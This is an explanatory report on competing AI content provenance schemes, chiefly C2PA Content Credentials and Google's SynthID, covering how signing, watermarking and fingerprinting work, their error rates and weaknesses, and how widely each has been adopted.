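# Which AI provenance standards are likely to win, and whether it matters for safety

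## How media files are signed, marked and checked

Content provenance is information about where an image, recording or text came from and how it was made or changed. Demand for it has grown because generative AI now produces pictures that people can't reliably tell from photographs. In a 2025 Microsoft study, participants identified AI-generated images correctly only 62% of the time (cited in Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026, *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*).

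Several provenance schemes are spreading. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for attaching a signed history to a file. Google's SynthID hides a signal in the content itself. Apple has begun signing photographs inside the camera, and China's law requires labels on AI-generated material. Some observers expect C2PA to become the common standard, some expect SynthID to become the default watermark, and others think provenance will stay divided between companies and countries. Observers also disagree about whether the outcome matters much. A single scheme that everyone checks might make deceptive fakes far easier to catch, or it might fail to prevent most of the harm because the people who make harmful fakes will avoid or strip the marks. Both questions depend on what each kind of mark can do and how it fails.

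### Hashes, signatures and metadata

A hash is a short string of characters that a program computes from a file. With an ordinary ("hard") hash, changing a single bit of the file changes the whole string, and nobody can feasibly build a second file with the same hash. Anyone who has recorded a file's hash can therefore compute it again later to check whether the file has changed. The hash does not show who made the file.

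A digital signature relies on two mathematically linked keys, one secret and one public. The signer's software combines the secret key with the file's hash to produce the signature. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature was made from that hash with the matching secret key, but can't use the public key to produce signatures. The public key doesn't identify its owner, so the person checking also needs a reason to believe that it belongs to a particular camera maker or AI company. Certificate issuers vouch for that link, and a checking tool has a trust list of the issuers whose signatures it accepts.

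Metadata is descriptive information stored in the same file as the picture. Cameras have long recorded the date and other details of a shot in metadata fields, which anyone can edit. C2PA adds a signature. Its signed block of statements about a file's origin and edits is called a manifest, and the public name for such records is Content Credentials. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft report, describes how a tool checks a file. The tool looks for a manifest, confirms the signature, looks for the signer's certificate on the trust list, then recomputes the picture's hash and compares it with the one in the manifest. If every step succeeds, the reader knows that this signer made these statements about exactly this file. The check doesn't show that the statements are true, so the reader still has to decide how far to trust the signer.

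### Watermarks and fingerprints

Fábrega, Bhattacharya and colleagues (2026) reviewed 49 policy documents from the United States and the European Union in *AI Watermarking* and found that legislators often use "watermarking" for almost any method of tracing AI content. In this report, a watermark is an imperceptible signal placed in the pixels or sound that a matching detector can read. Visible marks, such as a logo in the corner, are called labels.

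To add a watermark, an encoder nudges pixel values by amounts too small to notice, so that together they carry a string of bits. The detector then reads a string of the same length out of any image it receives, and it will do so even if nothing is there. On an unmarked image the bits come out roughly like coin flips. So the detector needs a rule for how many bits must agree with the expected string before it reports a match. If the string has n bits and the rule demands at least k matches, the chance that an unmarked image passes is the chance of k or more heads in n tosses:

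P = Σ C(n, i) / 2ⁿ, summed over i from k to n

Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested openly available watermarks. They required enough bits to match the expected string that the probability of a chance match was below one in a million. For PixelSeal, which carries 256 bits, that meant 167 matches. At the strength they rated best overall, all 85 test images still passed after JPEG compression at a quality setting of 75, which is common in sharing pipelines, but every bit survived in only 32% of them. A partial match is enough to check for a known string, but reading an unknown identification number off the image and looking it up requires either every bit to be right or an error-correcting code that repairs the damage.

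A fingerprint is a short description that software computes from a picture and stores in a database, so that altered copies can be matched to it later. Fingerprinting leaves the picture itself unchanged. The software uses a "soft" hash, which, unlike a hard one, gives similar pictures similar values. Meta's PDQ, for example, reduces a picture to a small grey version and keeps 256 bits describing its broad pattern of light and dark. Compression and resizing barely change those bits, but cropping changes them much more. When Kazempourradi and colleagues cropped pictures to 70% of their width and height, PDQ matched none of them to the original, while a fingerprint from the neural network DINOv2 matched 91%.

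An archive can fingerprint everything it already holds, which is an advantage over watermarks. But larger databases produce more false matches, because each lookup compares the picture with every entry. With N entries and a chance p of a false match on each comparison, an unregistered picture will produce N × p false matches on average. If p is one in ten million, the benchmark's database of about 99,000 images gives about one false match per hundred lookups. A database of ten million images would give about one per lookup.

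C2PA allows a watermark or fingerprint to serve as a soft binding, which links a file back to its manifest after the metadata is lost. This only works if somebody kept a copy of the manifest.

### Forensic detection and the two kinds of error

Forensic detection needs no mark placed in advance, so it is the main recourse against generators whose operators refuse to mark their output. A classifier, usually a neural network trained on real and synthetic examples, checks the content itself for traces of AI generation. Young and colleagues speculate that Microsoft's in-house classifiers reach about 95% accuracy on known generators when nobody is trying to fool them. They also cite research in which off-the-shelf tools had a precision below 70% on difficult test sets. Zhang and colleagues write that detectors do worse after ordinary post-processing, and that this problem is largely unsolved.

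All these methods produce both false positives, where they report AI origin or a match that isn't there, and false negatives, where they miss one that is. An accuracy figure alone doesn't show how many of each to expect. Suppose a classifier is right 95% of the time on both real and synthetic pictures, and 20 pictures in a batch of 1,000 are synthetic. It will flag 19 of the synthetic pictures and 49 real ones, so most of the pictures it flags are real.

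Marks placed in advance can do much better, but their error rate depends on the rule for deciding whether a mark is present as much as on the watermark itself. Kazempourradi and colleagues tested the detectors for TrustMark, another open watermark, on unmarked images, running each image through four times, once untouched and three times after routine processing. Depending on the version, the detectors reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of the images. The cause was the error-correcting code, which repairs any string close enough to a valid one, and random strings are sometimes close enough. When the testers instead compared the same readings with the string they expected, they got no false matches.

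Robustness also covers both removal and forgery. A mark is robust to removal if it survives routine processing and deliberate attempts to strip it, and robust to forgery if outsiders can't add it to content where it doesn't belong. A C2PA manifest is very easy to remove, since taking a screenshot is enough, but forging one requires the signer's secret key or a certificate obtained by theft or deceit. Watermarks tend to be hard to lose by accident, but anyone who works out the encoding method can add the mark to any picture.

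Public checking makes watermarks easier to attack. Young and colleagues warn of "oracle attacks", in which an attacker submits many versions of a picture to a public detector and learns the hidden pattern from the results. The owner of a watermark therefore has to trade openness against security. Signing avoids this trade-off, because checking a signature reveals nothing that helps anyone forge a signature.

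The two sorts of robustness can conflict in fingerprints. Kazempourradi and colleagues gave an attacker full knowledge of the method and allowed shifts of up to 4 of 256 brightness levels in each pixel. The attacker could make 87% of unrelated images match a chosen target under the fingerprint that had been best at recognising altered copies. The attack worked on only 6% of images against PDQ, a cruder fingerprint, even with shifts of 16 levels. A fingerprint whose values change smoothly as the picture changes tolerates edits well, but that smoothness also helps an attacker find the pixel changes that bring an image closer to a match.

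### "AI made this" and "a camera took this"

Provenance marks support either the claim that an AI system generated or edited the content, or the claim that the content came from a real camera sensor. Capture signing, in which the camera signs a photograph as it takes it, is meant to support the second claim.

A missing AI mark doesn't show that a picture is a photograph, and a missing camera signature doesn't show that it is fake. The AI mark depends on the cooperation of whoever runs the generator, and anyone can run an open model on their own computer without marking its output. The camera signature depends on the device and its settings. Apple's version, which Apple (2026) calls Apple Reference Image, exists only for pictures taken in a special mode on iPhone 18 Pro models, and MacRumors' *iPhone 18 Pro Introduces 'Apple Reference Image' to Verify Photo Authenticity* (2026) reports that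 owners in the EU and China could not capture such images at launch. A tool that searches for marks cannot distinguish a snapshot from a ten-year-old phone from a fake made with a privately run model, because it finds nothing in either. How much people can infer from a missing mark depends on coverage, the share of relevant content that is marked in the first place, and on how many marks are later lost.

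The two claims also attract different attacks. Someone passing off a fake wants to remove an AI mark and forge a camera signature. Someone trying to discredit a genuine photograph wants the reverse, and may not need to forge anything. In a scenario from Young and colleagues, the attacker opens a real photograph in an AI editor and makes one trivial change, and the editor accurately marks the result as AI-modified. A checking tool that reads only the watermark will report only that AI was involved, and the attacker can cite that result as proof of fakery. A tool that reads the full manifest can show the original picture and the small region that changed.

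Capture signing has weak points. The signature covers what reached the sensor, so a photograph of a staged scene, or of a fake on a high-quality screen, can still be validly signed. The owner of an ordinary personal computer can also alter any program on it, including the one that writes the manifest, and so get false statements signed with a genuine key. Young and colleagues consider current phones much easier to secure, and they regard protected hardware inside the device as essential before anyone places high confidence in a camera's claims.

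### One image from creation to screenshot

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT for a realistic picture of a flooded street. According to OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026), the company attaches C2PA metadata to such images and embeds a SynthID watermark in the pixels. The evidence of the image's origin is strongest when it is first generated. Anyone with a C2PA checking tool can read the manifest and see that OpenAI signed it, and OpenAI's public checker looks for both marks.

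The user now uploads the picture to a social media site. Some sites strip metadata during upload, and if this one does, a C2PA tool will find nothing in the posted copy. The watermark is still in the pixels, but only someone with access to a suitable detector can read it. If the image also carried a watermark holding an identification number, and a database held the matching manifest, the tool could fetch that manifest and compare hashes. Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifest, watermark and fingerprint checks, and found only two ways to reach high confidence: an intact manifest whose hash matches, or a watermark leading to a stored manifest whose hash matches.

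Most sites also recompress pictures to save space. This may slightly change every stored pixel value, so the hard hash no longer matches even if the site kept the manifest, though the site could sign a new manifest recording its own processing. A watermark should survive recompression and can still lead to the original record, but the reader can no longer be sure that recompression was the only change to the picture. Kazempourradi and colleagues did not test SynthID, but the open watermarks that met their entry standard survived compression, resizing, blurring and changes of brightness. Fingerprints also withstood these changes, but a fingerprint only helps if someone registered the image at the start.

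Finally, another user takes a screenshot and sends it to a friend. The phone writes a new file without the old metadata, so any remaining signal is in the pixels. OpenAI states that watermarks can survive screenshots better than metadata does, which is plausible but depends heavily on what the screenshot contains. In the benchmark's screenshot test, which pasted each picture into a larger image of a screen, TrustMark failed, and the best fingerprint matched only 18% of the copies to their originals. Trimming the screenshot back to the picture should make it behave more like a resized copy, which is a much easier case. Cropping the picture itself is riskier. When only half the width and height remained, TrustMark did no better than chance, while a watermark designed to be read from small regions still yielded 96% of its bits.

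The friend's picture may have a watermark, but it has no readable history, so a C2PA tool will not help. OpenAI's checker may identify the image as OpenAI's, if the friend thinks to try it. At its launch in May 2026, the checker covered only content from OpenAI's tools. If it finds no mark, it reports no conclusion about where the picture came from.

### The contenders in late 2026

| Scheme | Claim | Who controls it | Who can check it |
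|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA | The signer's account of the file's origin and edits | An industry coalition | Anyone with a C2PA tool, while the manifest is attached or recoverable |
| SynthID | A participating company's AI tool made or edited this | Google | Anyone with access to a detector from Google or a partner |
| Apple Reference Image | This is what the iPhone's sensor recorded | Apple | Users of Apple's Photos app and of other apps that adopt Apple's viewing software |
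| China's labels | AI generated or edited this | The Chinese government | Anyone who sees or hears the content, where the label is conspicuous |

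## The view that C2PA will become the common standard

Supporters of C2PA point out that media files pass through many companies' products. A photograph may be taken with a Sony camera, edited in Adobe's software and posted on TikTok, where a provenance record that only Sony's software could read would be useless to viewers. *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*, a review by the Adobe-founded Content Authenticity Initiative, which promotes the standard, argues that only an open specification with open-source code could solve this problem.

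Openness also makes C2PA easy to adopt and leaves companies little reason to start a rival. Any company can build a signing or checking tool from the published specification. The signatures use X.509 certificates, which web browsers and signed PDFs have relied on for decades. A company with unusual needs can add its own types of statement without asking the coalition. The coalition's members make cameras, editing software and AI generators, and some run social networks.

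No other format for signed metadata about AI-generated media has a comparable following. Young and colleagues call C2PA the leading and growing standards body on provenance. Even PetaPixel's June 2025 article *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck*, which criticizes the rollout, says C2PA still looks like the best way to verify photographs because it has come so far and is so widely agreed on. Apple's Reference Image is a possible rival, but only for photographs taken with a camera.

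These are good reasons to expect companies that sign AI-generated media to use C2PA's format, but weaker reasons to expect most pictures to carry a readable manifest when people see them. That depends on every product that handles a picture before it reaches the viewer.

### How a manifest is built

The program or device that writes a manifest starts with assertions, which are individual statements about the file. C2PA (2025) counts 20 standard types. An ordinary manifest needs at least two of them: a list of actions, such as "created" or "edited", and a hard binding, which contains a hash of the file. The hash leaves out the part of the file where the manifest will go, since a manifest can't contain its own hash.

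Next, the program writes the claim. C2PA (2026), version 2.3 of the technical specification, defines this as a structure that names the software and lists each assertion with that assertion's hash. The program signs the claim with the signer's secret key. One signature then protects everything, through a chain of hashes:

h₁ = hash(file without the manifest)

h₂ = hash(assertion containing h₁)

signature = sign(secret key, claim containing h₂)

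If someone changes a pixel, the file no longer matches h₁. An attacker could write a new h₁ into the assertion, but the assertion would then no longer match h₂. Writing a new h₂ into the claim would break the signature, which the attacker can't remake without the secret key.

A C2PA claim lists "created" assertions, which the signer vouches for, separately from "gathered" ones, which came from somewhere else. A caption the photographer types belongs in the gathered list, so a camera maker can sign the file without vouching for the caption.

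The program also attaches the signer's certificate. Certificates expire, so the program should ask an outside time-stamping service to confirm when the manifest existed. Otherwise, the manifest becomes invalid once the certificate expires. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) reports that some signed files have stopped validating within months although nobody changed them, and expired certificates are part of the reason.

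When someone edits a signed picture in software that supports C2PA, the editor keeps the old manifest and adds a new one. The new manifest names the old picture as an "ingredient", in this case a parent. Here is a simplified example for an AI-generated image that someone cropped once, with invented names and shortened hashes:

```
MANIFEST 1: written by the image generator
  Assertions
    Actions:       created by a generative AI model
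    Hard binding:  hash of the original picture = 7c1e...
  Claim
    Written by:    Example Image Generator
    Lists:         actions (hash a41f...)
                   hard binding (hash 09bd...)
  Signature
    Signer:        Example AI Company, 2 November 2026

MANIFEST 2 (active): written by the photo editor
  Assertions
    Ingredient:    parent = Manifest 1 (hash e65a...)
                   result when opened: trusted
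    Actions:       opened the parent, cropped it
    Hard binding:  hash of the cropped picture = b3d0...
  Claim
    Written by:    Example Photo Editor
    Lists:         ingredient (hash 52c8...)
                   actions (hash d917...)
                   hard binding (hash 6fa2...)
  Signature
    Signer:        Example Software Company, 3 November 2026
```

A checking tool can verify both signatures, but it can compare only Manifest 2's hash with the picture, because the file no longer contains the uncropped original. The AI company's signature shows that the company made some picture with the hash 7c1e. The photo editor checked the original on opening it and recorded the result, so the reader depends on the editor for the link between that picture and this one. Each edit therefore adds another company the reader has to trust.

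Someone who wants to hide the AI origin can't delete only Manifest 1, because Manifest 2 refers to it by its hash. But they can delete both, or use software that doesn't support C2PA to save a copy without them. A later tool can start a new record for that copy, but the earlier history will be missing. The specification also allows an editor to remove sensitive details from an earlier manifest, such as a photograph's location, as long as the new claim lists what the editor removed.

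The program that creates a file can make a lost manifest recoverable by recording a watermark or fingerprint, called a soft binding, in the manifest and storing a copy of the manifest in a searchable online repository. The specification forbids using a soft binding in place of the hard binding because altered copies of the file also match the soft binding.

### How a checking tool uses the trust list

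A checking tool begins with the active manifest, the last one in the file. C2PA's specification calls a manifest "Well-Formed" if its contents follow the format's rules. A "Valid" manifest also has a correct signature and a certificate that was in date and had not been revoked. A "Trusted" manifest is a Valid one whose certificate traces back to an issuer on a trust list the tool accepts. The tool also compares the picture with the hard binding.

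The gap between Valid and Trusted matters in practice. *Visual Attribution Limits and Graded Provenance Auditing in Commercial Video-Generation APIs* (2026), an audit from November, found C2PA manifests on videos from four commercial vendors. One of them, ByteDance's BytePlus, signed its Seedance videos with certificates that traced back to an issuer that Mozilla trusts for e-mail but C2PA's trust list does not include. A tool that accepts only C2PA's list can confirm that the signature is intact, but it cannot verify the signer's identity through an approved issuer.

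The specification lets the makers of checking tools add other trust lists and lets users accept individual signers. This makes it easier for newsrooms or governments to use C2PA on their own terms. It also means that two tools could read the same manifest correctly but give different results on whether its signer is trusted.

C2PA launched its official list as part of a conformance programme, which certifies certificate issuers and products that write or check manifests. Applicants sign a legal agreement and submit evidence that they meet the requirements. Certificate issuers record a security level in each signer's certificate, so a checking tool can in principle tell a well-protected camera from a less secure program. The official list replaces an interim one that C2PA froze on 1 January 2026. Files signed with interim-list certificates before they expired still count as valid under a "legacy"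 trust model, and C2PA encourages toolmakers to show users which files rely on that model.

### The coalition and its specification

The coalition brought together Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and Project Origin, which included Microsoft and the BBC, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026). *Content Credentials & the C2PA* (Parsons and Rosenthol, 2024), a presentation by two of Adobe's leading figures on the project, describes an early meeting of 50 organisations in San Jose, followed by a white paper and then the coalition, under the Linux Foundation. AgentWiki lists the founding members in February 2021 as Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic, a company that verifies photographs. Amazon, Google, Meta, OpenAI and Sony joined later.

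A steering committee guides C2PA's technical work. Sony has belonged to it since March 2022 and was its co-chair in December 2026, according to Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*. TikTok, previously a general member, joined the committee in July 2026 (C2PA, 2026). TikTok's support is useful because a social network decides whether its users see the credentials in the files they upload. But membership doesn't commit a company to C2PA alone. Google, for example, belongs to the coalition and also runs SynthID.

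Version 2.3 of the specification is dated 5 January 2026, and no later release appears in the coalition's announcements up to August. This version extends C2PA to live video and to plain text files, where the manifest is stored as invisible Unicode characters.

Progress towards an ISO standard has been slower. The draft, ISO 22144, entered a fast-track process in which a positive vote leads straight to publication. ASIS&T, an information science association and one of the bodies consulted, voted no in March 2025, according to its *ISO/DIS 22144, Authenticity of Information*. It approved of the technical details but wanted the coalition to update some of the references to other standards. *Authenticity of Information*, from the German standards body DIN, listed the project as a draft international standard in early 2025. By July 2026 DIN listed it as a committee draft, an earlier stage, and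 gave no reason for the change. The fast-track attempt seems to have failed, at least for now.

The delay holds up related work. *Authenticity of information*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute (ISS), describes a companion draft for PDF files that builds on ISO 22144. Many companies already sign files without ISO's approval. Approval would mainly help with governments and large buyers that prefer to cite formal international standards.

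### What the adoption figures count

Claims about C2PA's adoption can refer to the number of members, products whose makers have announced support, certified products, or signed files. These numbers can be very different, and the largest one cited is probably the number of members.

On 13 February 2026, C2PA (2026) marked its fifth anniversary with a post that said only that "thousands of companies and organizations" implemented the standard and contributed to its development. By 23 February, the post included the claim that "more than 6,000 members and affiliates have live applications" of Content Credentials. A few weeks earlier, the Content Authenticity Initiative had described its own membership as a global community of more than 6,000.

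So the 6,000 is most likely a count of the members of a group that promotes the standard. AgentWiki notes that the members include non-profits, schools and government bodies as well as companies, and many of these have no obvious reason to run an application that signs or checks files. The coalition may have a separate tally of live applications with the same total, but the post doesn't mention one. The number is good evidence that interest in C2PA is wide, but poor evidence that the standard is being used.

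Announced support is easier to check, though sources differ on the dates. For cameras, PetaPixel dates the first support from Leica and Nikon to 2022, followed by Sony and Fujifilm in 2024. Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* says Leica shipped the first C2PA camera in 2023. Both could be right if PetaPixel counted from the first announcements. *Dream machine* (2026), which includes an inventory of provenance tools, adds Canon's professional models.

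Support is often partial. Sony's service for photographers covered only still images in December 2026, although Sony has launched a separate video system and a camcorder that signs its footage. The photographers' service can check whether the camera recorded a three-dimensional subject or a flat image, which addresses one weakness of capture signing, that a camera can sign a photo of a fake image displayed on a screen.

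Google's Pixel 10 brought C2PA to ordinary phone users in 2025. Samsung's Galaxy S25 added credentials only to pictures with AI edits, not to untouched photographs. Apple's new iPhones sign reference photographs under the company's own scheme. *Dream machine* lists the editing programs Photoshop, Lightroom, Premiere and Capture One as supporting Content Credentials, and the video editors DaVinci Resolve, Final Cut Pro and Avid Media Composer as partially supporting them.

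AI generators are the most promising group for C2PA adoption. OpenAI signs the images it generates, and the November audit found manifests from four video vendors. A few companies run the most popular generators, and each can turn on signing for all its output at once. Camera makers have to wait for customers to replace their cameras, and often for photographers to turn the feature on.

Certification is a stricter test than announced support. C2PA publishes a list of conforming products, and the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Marketplace* marks certified products with a checkmark to distinguish them from other implementations. The anniversary post would have been a natural place to report how many products had passed, but it gave no total.

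Figures for signed files are even harder to find. When TikTok joined the steering committee, C2PA announced that the company had labelled over 3 billion pieces of content as AI-generated. TikTok did this using Content Credentials, invisible watermarks and its labelling tools for creators. The announcement doesn't break down the total by method, so the share that came from signed metadata is unknown.

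### The stalled rollout and the coalition's reply

In May 2025 the software company Digimarc released a browser extension that shows Content Credentials on web pages. PetaPixel tried it for two weeks and found it mostly useless, because almost no photographs published online had credentials. This was one journalist's experience, not a measured sample, but the explanation was plausible. PetaPixel's writer had asked every camera manufacturer about the slow rollout and found that they were waiting for news publishers to use the system, while publishers were waiting for more cameras to support it. C2PA's usefulness to each participant depends heavily on how many others have joined, which slows adoption while few have.

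PetaPixel also blamed the Content Authenticity Initiative for shifting its marketing towards labelling AI content. It argued that if every real photograph carried credentials, nobody would need to label fakes, because a picture without credentials would look suspicious. That would require nearly every camera in use to sign its pictures and nearly every website to preserve the signatures. Starting with the output of a few large AI companies is much easier, though it leaves out generators whose operators refuse to cooperate.

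The complaint continued into 2026. Decoder's *Reality is losing the deepfake war* (2026), a podcast episode from February, described C2PA as largely failing because of poor adoption and metadata that is easy to strip or ignore. Young and colleagues, who are more sympathetic, wrote the same month that products display the credentials inconsistently. Some platforms remove metadata on upload, and common software can too. In the November audit's tests, converting or simply repackaging videos with FFmpeg, a widely used free tool, always removed the manifests from all four vendors' files.

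The coalition's main reply is its conformance programme, which had a soft launch in June 2025 and was fully running later that year. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares it to the certification programmes for Bluetooth and Wi-Fi. A website that wants to display credentials needs some assurance that properly built products created them, and a camera maker wants to know that other companies' tools will read its signatures. Certification can give both more confidence to adopt the standard before others do, though *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* objects that the programme relies largely on companies to report their own compliance.

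Manufacturers had a strong commercial reason to make their Wi-Fi products work together, because a laptop that fails to connect annoys its owner at once. C2PA lacks this advantage, since few people would notice that their phone doesn't sign photographs or that a website has dropped a manifest. Certification also doesn't require a website to preserve or display credentials. It helps with the quality of C2PA products, but the 2025 complaint was mostly that there were too few of them.

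Better evidence against a permanent stall is that some organisations have gone ahead without waiting for everyone else. The British government began a trial of credentials on some of its own content in October 2026 (Government Communications, *Content Credentials*). Kodera (2026), reporting for the Japanese news site ITmedia on a provenance summit in Tokyo that month, wrote that C2PA's role was shifting from exposing fakes to proving that real footage is real, and gave the example of Ukraine's public broadcaster, which faces wartime disinformation. A broadcaster or government can sign everything it publishes and tell its audience where to check, so it benefits even if most other pictures online remain unsigned. AI companies have less to gain from signing when others don't, but the rule on signed metadata in the EU's code of practice is another reason for them to sign.

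## The view that Google's SynthID will become the default watermark

The case for SynthID starts from C2PA's main weakness, which is that an upload or a screenshot can remove the manifest. A watermark may then be the only mark left for a viewer to check. In May 2026 heise online's *Finally uniform AI labeling?* reported that Google wanted SynthID to set a new standard for watermarks. OpenAI, the South Korean internet company Kakao and the speech-generation company ElevenLabs had announced they would use it.

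Google's biggest advantage is its reach. Few people will visit a different website to check for each AI company's watermark, and Google DeepMind's product page, *Google SynthID*, lists checks in the Gemini app, Search and Chrome. A company with its own watermark has to attract people to its own checker. When a rival adopts SynthID instead, a single upload can also check for output from that rival's generators, which gives people more reason to use Google's detector and other companies more reason to join.

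Partners would also find it awkward to leave SynthID. Google can keep improving its detector, but it has to keep old marks readable because content already in circulation carries them (Rijo, *Explaining SynthID*, 2026). A partner that switched to another watermark would probably still need Google's technology to identify everything it had already released.

### How SynthID marks an image

SynthID marks a picture after the generator has made it. The encoder, which adds the mark, and the decoder, which detects it, are both neural networks, and developers of such systems usually train the two together. During training, the encoder marks a picture, software compresses or crops it, and the decoder tries to read the mark. Training then adjusts both networks to make the mark easier to read and harder to see.

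*SynthID-Image* (2025), Google DeepMind's paper on the system, explains that this design works with any generative model. A company can therefore add SynthID to an existing generator without retraining it, which makes the watermark easy to offer to rivals. But the design also lets people running an open model skip the marking step.

The decoder scores how likely it is that a mark is present and tries to read a hidden message, called the payload. Rijo puts the payload of SynthID-O, the version for outside partners, at 136 bits in a 512-by-512-pixel picture. The payload can show which company or product marked the picture. Google keeps the score and the payload separate so that a damaged picture can still count as marked when the payload is unreadable.

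Google then has to decide how high a score is high enough. It compares the score with those of a calibration set, a collection of pictures that it knows to be unmarked. If the set has n pictures and the new picture scores s, the standard calculation is:

p = (1 + number of unmarked pictures scoring s or more) / (n + 1)

A small p means that unmarked pictures rarely score this high. With n calibration pictures, the smallest possible p is 1/(n + 1), so a detector that allows one false positive in a thousand needs at least 999 of them. Google also uses a set of marked pictures to control false negatives, and the detector can return no result when the score is ambiguous. Google aims for a false positive rate well under 1%. At a million checks a day, a 1% rate could produce up to 10,000 false alarms.

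Google leaves images such as flat-coloured logos and nearly uniform backgrounds unmarked, because even a faint pattern would show on them.

Google has published the general design of SynthID-O and its own test results, but not the trained networks, so outsiders can't run the image detector on their own computers. When Google opened its detector to the public, it did not publish the service's error rates.

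### How SynthID marks text

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. The model gives every possible next token a probability, and software then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe a method, SynthID-Text, that changes only this random pick:

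1. The software combines a secret key with the previous four tokens to produce a number called a seed.
2. It uses the seed to give each possible token a score of 0 or 1 for each round of a knockout tournament.
3. It draws candidate tokens according to the model's own probabilities and pairs them off. The token with the higher score for that round goes through, and chance settles ties. The last token left is the one the model writes.

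A three-round tournament needs eight candidates. The researchers generally used 30 rounds, which would need about a billion candidates, but a mathematical shortcut avoids drawing them all.

Anyone with the key can recalculate the scores from the finished text, without access to the language model. The scores average about one half in unmarked text and higher in marked text, and the detector measures this difference.

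A tournament with a single round is enough to show why detection needs long passages and some freedom of wording. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) uses the sentence "The weather today was cold and…", which could continue with "grey" or "overcast". Suppose that the model gives each word a probability of 50%. The software draws two candidates, and half the time they are the same word, which has a score of 1 half the time. When they differ, the winner has a score of 1 unless both words have a score of 0, so the chance is three quarters. Overall, the chosen word scores 1 with probability ½ × ½ + ½ × ¾, or 62.5%. If D is the chance that the two candidates differ, the general rule is:

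chance of scoring 1 = ½ + D/4

Anthropic's other example is "Isaac Newton's most famous work was called Principia…", where the only correct next word is "Mathematica". Here D is close to zero, so the chosen word scores 1 about half the time, as in unmarked text. If the model gives one word a 90% probability and another 10%, D is 0.18 and the chance of scoring 1 is 54.5%.

A detector can identify a watermark from a long run of words, but a single word scoring 1 is almost no evidence. To keep false positives below 1%, a detector should require at least 63 ones in 100 words, or at least 224 in 400. The table shows how often watermarked text would meet these thresholds if the model had the same freedom in choosing every word.

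| Model's choice at each word | Average share of ones | Detected at 100 words | Detected at 400 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two words, 50% each | 62.5% | About 50% | Over 99% |
| Two words, 90% and 10% | 54.5% | About 5% | About 29% |
| Only one possible word | 50% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

Extra rounds gather more evidence from each word, so real systems do better than this on short passages, but they have the same limits. OpenAI's textGrain, a different text watermark, has similar limits. In OpenAI's tests with a 1% false positive target, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Detection was substantially lower on mathematics, where the model has less choice of words.

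Editing weakens SynthID-Text quickly because the seed for each token depends on the previous four tokens. Replacing one token can change the score at that position and at the next four. If someone replaces 10% of the tokens at random, about 59% (0.9⁵) keep their original scores, and if they replace 25%, about 24% do.

The watermark has little effect on quality when each match has only two tokens. Over many seeds, "grey" and "overcast" still come up equally often. Google tested this on nearly 20 million live Gemini responses and found no significant difference in users' ratings. *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, describes an earlier method that makes the model favour a randomly chosen set of "green" words, which shifts the model's probabilities. SynthID-Text can also make its mark stronger, with some loss of quality, by putting more than two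 tokens into each match.

Google has been much more open about SynthID for text than for images. It published the full text method, in which only the key must stay secret, and released the code under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets other companies modify it and use it commercially without asking.

### How rivals came to adopt it

Google DeepMind launched SynthID in August 2023 as a trial for some business customers of its Imagen image generator, and extended it to text and video in May 2024. In May 2025, Google's *SynthID Detector* announced a website where selected testers could check content for the watermark, and a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia to mark output from Nvidia's Cosmos models. Google had marked more than 10 billion items by then, and more than 20 billion by November 2025, when its *How we're bringing AI image verification to the Gemini app* announced that ordinary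 users could check images.

On 19 May 2026 OpenAI announced that it was adding SynthID to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its developer API. The Next Web's *OpenAI adopts C2PA standard and Google's SynthID* noted that this was the first time SynthID would appear in a major competitor's output. OpenAI also announced that its image products now met C2PA's conformance requirements.

OpenAI had already put visible marks on videos from its Sora generator and an audio watermark in Voice Engine, its speech generator. Its choice of a competitor's technology is therefore fairly strong evidence that SynthID offered something OpenAI could not easily match, whether in quality or in the number of people who could check for it. On 31 July OpenAI extended its use of SynthID to audio and let developers check for the watermark from their own software.

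Google was expanding its detector at the same time. In May, *Google expands AI content checks across Search & Chrome* (Tarre, 2026) reported the new checks and said that more than 100 billion images and videos had been marked. People had already used verification in the Gemini app 50 million times.

In early October Google opened the SynthID Detector website to everyone. A user signs in and uploads an image, video or sound file, and the site shows whether it found a watermark and, for video and audio, which segments carry one. The site recognised marks from Google, OpenAI, Nvidia and Kakao (Rijo, 2026, *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*). ElevenLabs was not on the list, although it had announced its support in May, so an announcement of support does not mean that the public can check a company's output.

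Apple had not joined the working system either. Google DeepMind said the detector would cover Apple's content "soon", and *Google's cross-model AI detection tool is finally available for all* (Simons, 2026) also reported that Apple support was coming. Apple's use of SynthID would identify content made with its AI tools and is separate from its capture signing. If Apple follows through, SynthID will cover the AI features of both major phone systems.

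gen-ai.news' *Google says 180 billion images and videos now carry SynthID watermarks* (2026) reported Google's new total when the detector opened. Fernandez (2026), in *Filigrane IA*, adds that Google also counted 240,000 years of audio, four times its figure for May. The number of images and videos had grown by about 80 billion in 141 days, or roughly 570 million a day. Google put the number of checks at a million a day, about one for every 570 newly marked items.

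The 180 billion figure shows that Google can run a watermark at very large scale. It is weaker evidence that SynthID is becoming the industry's default, because Google automatically marks the output of many of its own services and has not said how much of the total came from partners. The figure also doesn't show how many of the items were published.

### The rival watermarks

Meta's researchers, by contrast, have released their watermarks openly. These include PixelSeal, one of the image watermarks that Kazempourradi and colleagues tested, and the text software in Facebook Research's *Post-hoc LLM watermarking toolkit*. The toolkit can mark existing text by having a watermarked language model rephrase it, and it can look for signs that someone trained a model on watermarked text.

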